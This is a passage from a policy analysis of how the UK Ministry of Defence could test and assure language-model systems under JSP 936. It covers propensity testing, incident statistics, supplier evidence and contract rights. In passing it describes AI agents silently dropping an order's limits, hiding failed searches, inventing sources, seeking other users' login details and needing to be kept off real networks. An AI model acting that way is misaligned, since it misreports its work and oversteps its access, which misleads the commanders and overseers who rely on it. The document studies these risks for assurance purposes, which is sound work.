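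This does not mean that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of a clean draft would be 0.99 each time, and the chance of 300 in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. The team can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. With 3,000 clean runs, the upper limit falls to about 0.1 per cent. (A convenient rule is to divide three by the number of runs.)

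Even a rate of 0.1 per cent may be too high. If headquarters across the Army use the assistant 10,000 times a year, or about 27 times a day, that rate would produce an average of ten bad drafts a year. To bring the upper limit down to one a year, the team would need about 30,000 runs without a bad draft, and expert planners would have to check them all.

These figures also depend on several easily broken assumptions. The runs must be independent. If the team had only 30 orders and ran each ten times, and the model responded to each order in much the same way every time, the team would have about 30 pieces of evidence, and the upper limit would be nearer 10 per cent than 1. The planners must also recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles. The model, its instructions and its memory must stay as they were during the tests, and the test orders must resemble the ones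 the assistant will receive in use.

The last assumption may well be false. People who design exercises usually make sure that the order can be carried out, because an impossible one would hold up the planning. Suppose that in real operations 5 per cent of orders are impossible as written, and that in 40 per cent of those the assistant drops a limit without saying so. It would then fail in 2 per cent of all uses, twice the upper limit the team calculated, although the team's arithmetic was correct.

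A propensity test with just ten impossible orders would have a better than 99 per cent chance of showing this tendency at least once, as a dropped limit. The advantage is greater for rare situations. If only one order in 1,000 is impossible, a random sample of 300 real orders has about an 11 per cent chance of producing the failure, while the chance with the ten purpose-built orders is unchanged.

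But the risk owner would still need to know how often impossible orders arrive. If one order in 20 were impossible, the Army would get 200 bad drafts a year, and if one in 1,000 were, it would get four. Anthropic has the same problem with its flag exercise, since it does not know how often the conditions that provoke the harmful acts occur in real use. The Ministry team could at least estimate the rate by checking old operational orders and, once the assistant is in use, by counting the impossible orders that arrive.

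### The study that would settle the matter

This evidence supports propensity testing when someone can guess which situations matter, but it does not establish that propensity scores predict incidents after deployment better than task scores do. That would require a study that records both kinds of score before deployment and counts incidents afterwards, and no such study has been found.

A study of how well these tests predict incidents might cover 40 systems that different organisations are about to start using. Testers would give each system performance tests and propensity tests suited to its job, and deposit the results with a third party so that nobody could change them later. For the next year, reviewers who had not seen the scores would examine a random sample of each system's records and count incidents under one fixed definition. The researchers would then measure how well each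 kind of score predicted incident rates, and whether adding propensity scores improved predictions based on performance scores alone.

If the 40 systems each handled 50,000 tasks, with one incident per 10,000 tasks, there would be about 200 incidents, although reviewers reading a sample would see fewer. That might be enough to detect a strong relationship but probably not a weak one, because the relationship is measured across only 40 systems, however many incidents each one produces.

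METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a register kept by an American organisation that evaluates AI, could be a starting point for studying whether propensity tests predict incidents. It leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. If a study counted those as incidents, it would partly be using propensity tests to predict the results of propensity tests. But of the 24 incidents that METR took from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, so a company that publishes its failures would look worse than one that doesn't. A study would also have to compare the number of incidents with the number of tasks performed, or the most widely used system will look the most dangerous.

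The hardest problem is that people act on test results. If a team learns that its agent tends to look for other users' login details, it will presumably remove those details. The agent then causes no incidents, and the propensity test looks like a bad predictor even though the team prevented the incidents by acting on its result. To avoid this, the researchers would have to count attempts that the controls blocked as well as actual harm, or run the systems alongside the staff for a while without using the systems' output.

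The Ministry could start with a small version of this. The planning assistant could draft options for six months while planners continued to work without it, and the team could compare its conduct with both sets of earlier scores before anybody relied on a draft. One system would provide little evidence, but if every project did the same and defined incidents the same way, the Ministry would eventually have its 40 cases.

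## Whether the Ministry can obtain and judge the evidence

Most of the language models the Ministry might want belong to companies it does not control, many of them American. A team can run its own trials on such a model, but the company knows much more about how it trained the model, what went wrong in earlier tests and what it plans to change. The Ministry therefore depends partly on what the company will share, and someone in the Ministry must be able to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

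### What suppliers have to provide

Paragraph 165 requires every model developed for real-world use to come with enough information for people to use, reuse or develop it with the risks in mind. Before anyone reuses or retrains a model, the risk owner must be satisfied that they have this information, including any "known errors and weaknesses" (paragraph 166).

The word "known" creates an incentive not to test. A developer that has never checked whether its model invents sources has no such weakness to report, so its paperwork may look better than that of a competitor that checked and found that its model does. A risk owner can largely avoid this problem by asking what the developer tested as well as what it found.

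The Ministry of Defence must also have the same confidence in AI from outside as in AI it builds itself (paragraph 198). It admits that this confidence can be harder to establish than with traditional software, and that its teams "may have to stand up additional assurance capabilities" where evidence falls short. So if a supplier cannot or will not provide the evidence, the Ministry has more work to do to meet the same standard. Pollard repeated the rule on 17 October 2025, when an MP asked about placing testing and transparency requirements on private defence contracts. The rule sets the level of confidence but not the kind of test, so it supports neither reading of "understanding" over the other.

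Suppose a small British company sells the Army a planning assistant built on an American language model. Under paragraph 200, the Army's team must make the company demonstrate its competence, which for a safety-related use means having the right people, processes and experience, and evidence for the safety argument. Under paragraph 201, the company must also develop "compelling arguments" that the American model has not undermined confidence in the assistant.

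The company may know little more about the model than the Army does. As evidence, it could offer trials of the whole assistant, the limits it has placed on what the model can do, or the developer's published results. The fact that millions of people use the model would be weak evidence, because how it handles requests for recipes and cover letters reveals little about how it would plan a withdrawal under fire.

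Paragraph 113 also requires the RAISO, acting through delegates, to be satisfied that AI developed abroad meets the Ministry's 2022 policy on ambitious, safe and responsible AI. This includes the provision of a "Statement of AI Ethics Assurance". The surrounding passage is mostly about allies, but the wording covers any AI from outside the UK, including a commercial model that the Ministry trains further. Because the 2022 policy includes the principle of understanding, the RAISO's delegate and the risk owner may both have to decide whether an accuracy score is enough, and they may decide differently.

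### Who decides and who checks

Under paragraph 21, teams should consult the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit for further direction on the policy and the Defence AI Centre for technical guidance. The unit is therefore the closest the directive has to an official interpreter. Nothing in Part 1 requires it to publish its answers, so it could already have advised a project on propensity testing without outsiders knowing. Authority is also spread widely. The Ministry of Defence wrote in its 2022 AI strategy that there is "no single overall owner for AI in Defence", and that the unit and the centre jointly manage strategic coherence.

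RAISOs have the main duty to ensure that checks happen. They must ensure that appropriate assurance is in place across the AI projects they are accountable for (paragraph 101) and set up roles with defined responsibilities and competencies (paragraph 103). When a system moves to another organisation, the new RAISO "must understand and accept the risk" of using it (paragraph 102). This requirement is slightly at odds with the 2025 report on RAISOs, in which the Ministry of Defence describes the role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". A RAISO taking over a network agent would have to rely on somebody else's account of what the agent does when it meets a restriction.

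Each year, the executive board of every major part of the Ministry must send the Second Permanent Under Secretary a Statement of AI Ethical Assurance, supported by auditable evidence (paragraph 99). This gives senior officials a reason to ask questions, but a statement about the whole Army is unlikely to cover how one summariser handles a missing page. That detail would have to be in the supporting evidence, and someone would have to look for it there.

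The public sees only a summary of the statements. In the first summary, from October 2025, the Ministry described its implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage" but also concluded that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity. Both may be true, since some organisations were not yet using AI. But the summary does not give the number of systems teams had tested, rejected or withdrawn, so an outsider cannot check the second claim. *Beyond accuracy* likewise argues that giving people responsibilities in civil guidance does not establish that their checks work.

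For large projects and those with significant ethical risk, paragraph 105 recommends at least an ethics manager and an "Independent Ethics Assurance mechanism", which could provide a more independent check. The paragraph uses "should", so a project could go ahead without either if it had a good reason.

### Whether anyone outside can enforce the rules

No outside body appears to have the power to enforce JSP 936. The Ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel includes academics, people from industry and civil society, and some critics. By October 2025 it had met ten times and reviewed draft policy and real cases, but its role is to advise. MPs can question ministers, hold inquiries and embarrass the Ministry, but they cannot order a project team to run a test.

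The courts are less likely to enforce the directive. English courts sometimes hold a department to its own published policy, but words such as "sufficient" and "appropriate" would give the Ministry plenty of room to defend itself. Regulators of data protection, equality and workplace safety have powers that could matter for a recruitment tool. Those powers would be less relevant to a planning assistant that ignores a boundary in an order without flagging it.

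The strongest sanction is therefore internal. The people who approve a project can refuse approval until they see the evidence they want, so a committee reviewing a Major risk has considerable power over what the team tests, provided it knows what to ask for.

### The cards

The Defence AI Centre's handbook is the most practical help the Ministry is known to offer. Whittaker describes a map of the assurance process that covers recommended activities, the evidence required and how a development team can escalate problems to its RAISO. The evidence goes into the model and system cards, and data cards add context.

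The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* offers a similar template for AI that security bodies buy from industry. Its system card covers legal, supply chain, performance, security and ethical matters.

| Tool | Main subjects | Where a model's tendencies might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Handbook's model card | Purpose, performance, risks and limitations of one model | Under risks or limitations, such as "invents a source when none is given" |
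| Handbook's system card | Risks and environment of the whole system | In the effects of giving the model tools, memory or access |
| The Alan Turing Institute's template | Law, supply chain, performance, security and ethics | Under performance, security or ethics, depending on the tendency |
| AI Model Arena | Performance, reliability, robustness and security | In the results, if the test includes a situation that brings the tendency out |

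None of the three cards has propensity as a main heading. A team could record propensity test results in any of them, but a blank under "limitations" may mean either that the model did well or that nobody tested it. A simple improvement would be to ask teams to list the situations they tested, including those that caused no trouble.

The term "system card" can also cause confusion. AI companies use it for the long reports they publish with new models. Such a report may describe thousands of tests of a model's behaviour, but it cannot describe a headquarters' database, staff or working habits, which a system card in the handbook's sense should cover.

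### The AI Model Arena

The Arena, the Defence AI Centre's platform for comparing suppliers' models, went live in March 2026, according to *AI in defence*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The centre developed it with the British company Advai and a government investment fund, after the Royal Navy had tested several suppliers' models side by side.

The Defence AI Centre expects automated evaluation eventually to give "the same insight as more intensive review techniques" in much less time. That seems plausible for a model that finds ships in photographs, because a computer can compare its answers with labelled pictures. It is much less likely for a planning assistant, because an experienced planner may need twenty minutes to work out whether a draft plan has dropped one of the commander's limits without a warning.

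None of the Arena's known competitions has been about language models. One was for computer vision, and another, listed on Find a Tender, the government's site for contract notices, is for AI-enabled swarming, with a supplier session on 9 September 2026. Suppliers who reach its second stage work more closely with military users and with increasingly representative data. The same design would suit language models well. A first stage could use cheap general trials to remove the worst candidates, and a second could test the rest on real staff work, including orders that no plan can satisfy.

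CSIS finds that the Arena evaluates models in realistic and adversarial conditions, but that it is not permanently established and has no defined process for using its results in monitoring after purchase. If an Arena test showed that a model tended to hide failed searches, the unit that later used the model might never find out. CSIS wants the results included in the model card and used as a baseline for checks in service.

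The Ministry has no known public guide from 2026 specifically on testing language models, only the general guidance on test and evaluation updated in January.

### Which models the evidence has to cover

A search found no published list of the language models the Ministry uses. A guest article published by the trade body techUK (2026) describes defence uses of language models, including interpreting wargames, processing reconnaissance data and answering questions about procurement policy, but names no model. The leadership also names no model in its letter of June 2026, but promises to work with the American government to help the UK gain access to leading American models.

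Outsiders therefore cannot match published test results to anything the Ministry runs. The Ministry may have some difficulty too. In its 2025 report on RAISOs, it concluded that most of its organisations had a strong understanding of where they used AI, but Thomas reported a year later that the Ministry does not centrally track AI use in policy documents. Both findings can be true if most AI use in policy documents counts as low-risk office work outside the directive. But if a developer announced that one version of its model often misquotes legislation, the Ministry might struggle to find the policy papers affected.

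Keeping track will become harder as models become easier to replace. On 2 December 2026, the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the first two winners of a government scheme to buy from British AI companies. One of them, Arondite, has a £3.1 million contract to let defence switch between suppliers' models without changing the systems around them, according to Military Technologies' *First Sovereign AI procurement contracts go to Arondite and Doubleword* (2026). The work extends a platform that the Royal Navy and 16 Air Assault Brigade already use.

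This is a sensible way to avoid dependence on one company, but the evidence does not transfer as easily as the software. If a headquarters changes the model in its planning assistant, the earlier test results describe a different product. The team would need trials that it could repeat at every change, with much of the marking automated. Otherwise, switching would mean either long delays or untested models.

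The other winner, Doubleword, will give the government 18 months of access to UK-hosted open-weight models, which users can download and run. Such models are easier to test because the user controls the version and does not need the developer's permission to study it. The announcement does not establish that the Ministry of Defence will use them.

### Whether the Ministry has the people

In their statements for 2025, the RAISOs said their most significant challenge was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. The Ministry of Defence also reported that suppliers varied in capability, that contract terms were inconsistent, and that some organisations lacked the maturity to buy AI well. The Ministry deserves credit for publishing this, and outside research is broadly consistent with these findings.

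*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, a January 2026 paper by research centres at the Alan Turing Institute (CETaS) and Imperial College London (CSEP), finds that in-house knowledge, staffing and infrastructure are insufficient to assure AI at scale. The paper's concept of assurance includes confidence that a system does nothing it should not do, and a score for completed tasks cannot provide that confidence.

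Cockburn and Farrow reach a similar conclusion from the text of JSP 936. Their eight problem areas include the adequacy of evidence and argument, the management of evidence, human-AI interaction and ethics, according to PulseAugur. They see the directive as a foundation that needs better methods, guidance and organisational capability before it can work properly. They based their findings on a structured interpretation of the directive's requirements, which can identify where teams are likely to struggle but not how many do.

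The shortage matters because test results usually need interpretation. Suppose a supplier reports that its agent "passed 1,200 safety scenarios". An experienced buyer would ask how many of them involved a missing permission, who marked the results, which version the supplier tested, and whether similar scenarios appeared in training. A less experienced buyer might file the report without asking these questions. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *AI Assurance for UK National Security*, warn that assurance can turn into rubber-stamping when the customer's scrutiny is weak. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article published by techUK, argues that a buyer who cannot describe how a system fails has to rely on the vendor.

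CSIS describes a course called "How to buy AI" and a skills programme for commercial officers, which took its first recruits in March 2025. It judges that this training cannot match the amount of AI the Ministry intends to buy. It proposes basic training for every procurement officer, more advanced training for those who handle riskier AI, and secondments from industry and universities in the meantime.

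Where in-house competence is insufficient, paragraph 186 already requires teams to bring in outside organisations to supervise staff and develop their skills. But outside help may be scarce too, since techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* reports that various factors limit both supply and demand for assurance services. CSIS suggests a contract route for buying tests directly from accredited companies independent of the AI supplier. That would be an improvement, but the Ministry would still need people who could judge whether a tester had been thorough.

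### Rights that have to be in the contract

A team with the necessary expertise may still lack the right to run the tests. According to CSIS, the Ministry's standard contract conditions on intellectual property and technical data were designed for things like patents and technical documents, and do not properly cover training data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Paragraph 203 of JSP 936 only recommends considering access to data, algorithms and models in contracts.

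CSIS proposes that suppliers above a certain threshold disclose which foundation models their products contain, both when they win the contract and whenever this changes materially. It also suggests a minimum notice period before a supplier changes its service. Both would help with paragraph 201, since a team can ask for an argument about a component only if it knows the product contains it.

A team can test a model's tendencies with much less than full access to its weights, though full access would be useful. The team needs a version of the model that stays fixed during the trials, complete logs of what the model did, permission to try to make it misbehave, and the developer's own test results. A large AI company might agree to these and still refuse to hand over its weights.

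The team has to ask early for the right to see the logs. Hogan Lovells points out that procurement law often limits changes to a contract after its award, so this right may be hard to add once the first strange result appears. The firm illustrates the danger with a fictional tool, Raven Assist, which a defence organisation buys in a hurry to help analysts sort sensor data. The supplier's terms forbid using it to select or guide lethal force. Staff gradually use it closer to live missions, until its output becomes one of several inputs to a decision about where to send a drone. The customer argues that a human made the decision, and the supplier replies that its restriction was meant to prevent such use.

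When a tool is given a new job, the test evidence still describes the original one. A tool that ranks sensor reports acceptably for an analyst with an hour to spare may tend to put the most alarming report first, which could matter much more to someone with two minutes to choose a target. Hogan Lovells advises customers to use the Arena to explore likely boundaries and failures early, but accepts that a test before deployment cannot settle questions that arise once several groups rely on a tool. Access permissions and audit logs would help after deployment, and if somebody reads the logs, they also provide evidence of the tool's tendencies in real use.

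### Reusing the developer's own results

The easiest propensity evidence for the Ministry to obtain is in the system card that a developer publishes with its model. The developer can test versions that nobody else sees and search millions of its own records, while the Ministry needs only a few days to read the card. A team that hasn't read it could hardly claim to know the model's "known errors and weaknesses" under paragraph 166. For a low-risk tool, a card that reports relevant tests may be all the propensity evidence the team needs.

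For riskier uses, the first difficulty is that the developer tested the model in a different environment. Suppose a card reports that a model invents a source in 1 per cent of answers when it can search the web. On a secure military network with no internet connection, the model may have to answer from memory, and the rate could be far higher. When performance has been demonstrated in another environment, paragraph 175 requires teams to analyse, understand and mitigate the differences. The rule concerns "performance", and it would be odd to count accuracy as performance but not the rate of invented sources.

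Cards also go out of date, since a supplier may change a commercial model several times during a contract. A card for version 4 is a reasonable guide to what to test in version 4.1, but it does not replace the tests on updates that paragraph 172 requires.

Military fine-tuning, meaning further training on defence material, creates a bigger gap. The Ministry might train a model on old operational orders so that it writes in the right format and stops refusing to discuss weapons. The same training could weaken other habits, such as admitting that information is missing, because staff seldom write "I don't know" in orders. Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning during further training, can affect a model's behaviour as well as its skills. The developer's results describe the model before fine-tuning, and only the team that fine-tuned it is in a position to find out how it behaves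 afterwards.

The developer also has an interest in selling the model. That need not make it dishonest, and some companies have published embarrassing failures in detail. But companies choose which situations to test, how to describe the results and what to leave out, as OpenAI did with its agents' edits to the German-language wiki.

A team can check a card without repeating all of it, by picking the two or three published results closest to its own use and running a small version of each test on its own system. Suppose the card gives a 2 per cent rate of hiding a failed search, and the team finds nine cases in 100 trials. If the true rate on its system were 2 per cent, nine or more cases would occur in only about one in 5,000 such tests, so the team should stop relying on the published figure and investigate.

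A test result that agrees with the card is weaker evidence than one that contradicts it. A system with a true rate of 5 per cent would produce three or fewer cases in 100 trials about a quarter of the time, so a result that low would be consistent with the card's figure of 2 per cent but would not confirm it. The team would need more trials if the difference between 2 and 5 per cent mattered to the risk owner. Even so, 100 trials might take a few days and would give the risk owner evidence that did not come from the supplier.

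### Help from the AI Security Institute

AISI could ease several of these problems. It is a government body that already tests leading models, it has no product to sell, and it employs the kind of specialists the Ministry is short of. In the letter of June 2026, the Ministry promised to work with AISI to "explore the development" of ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task".

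The promise is only to explore, and "any task" is very ambitious. AISI can find out whether a model generally conceals its failures, but only someone like a logistics officer would know that a missing fuel figure matters more than a missing date. More realistically, AISI would build reusable trials, such as a denied permission, an impossible instruction or a document with pages missing, and each project would fill them with its own material. The project's experts would then judge how serious the failures were. This would also suit a system whose model changes often, because the trials could be rerun.

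Some of the material would be classified, so AISI's staff would need clearance and somewhere secure to work. They would also need to keep agents away from real networks, as AISI's experience with Mythos 5 showed. CSIS suggests that Dstl provide secure facilities for the Arena, which could presumably also host joint trials. CSIS gives AISI only a supporting role, contributing to training courses and advising on how to evaluate capabilities.

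Neither proposal would require AISI's approval for the Ministry's systems, and a risk owner could still accept a model that AISI had criticised. But paragraph 87 would require the risk owner to record the reasons, which would be harder to do casually if the file held a critical report from another part of government. A search on 5 December 2026 found no announcement that the joint work has produced a service that project teams can use.
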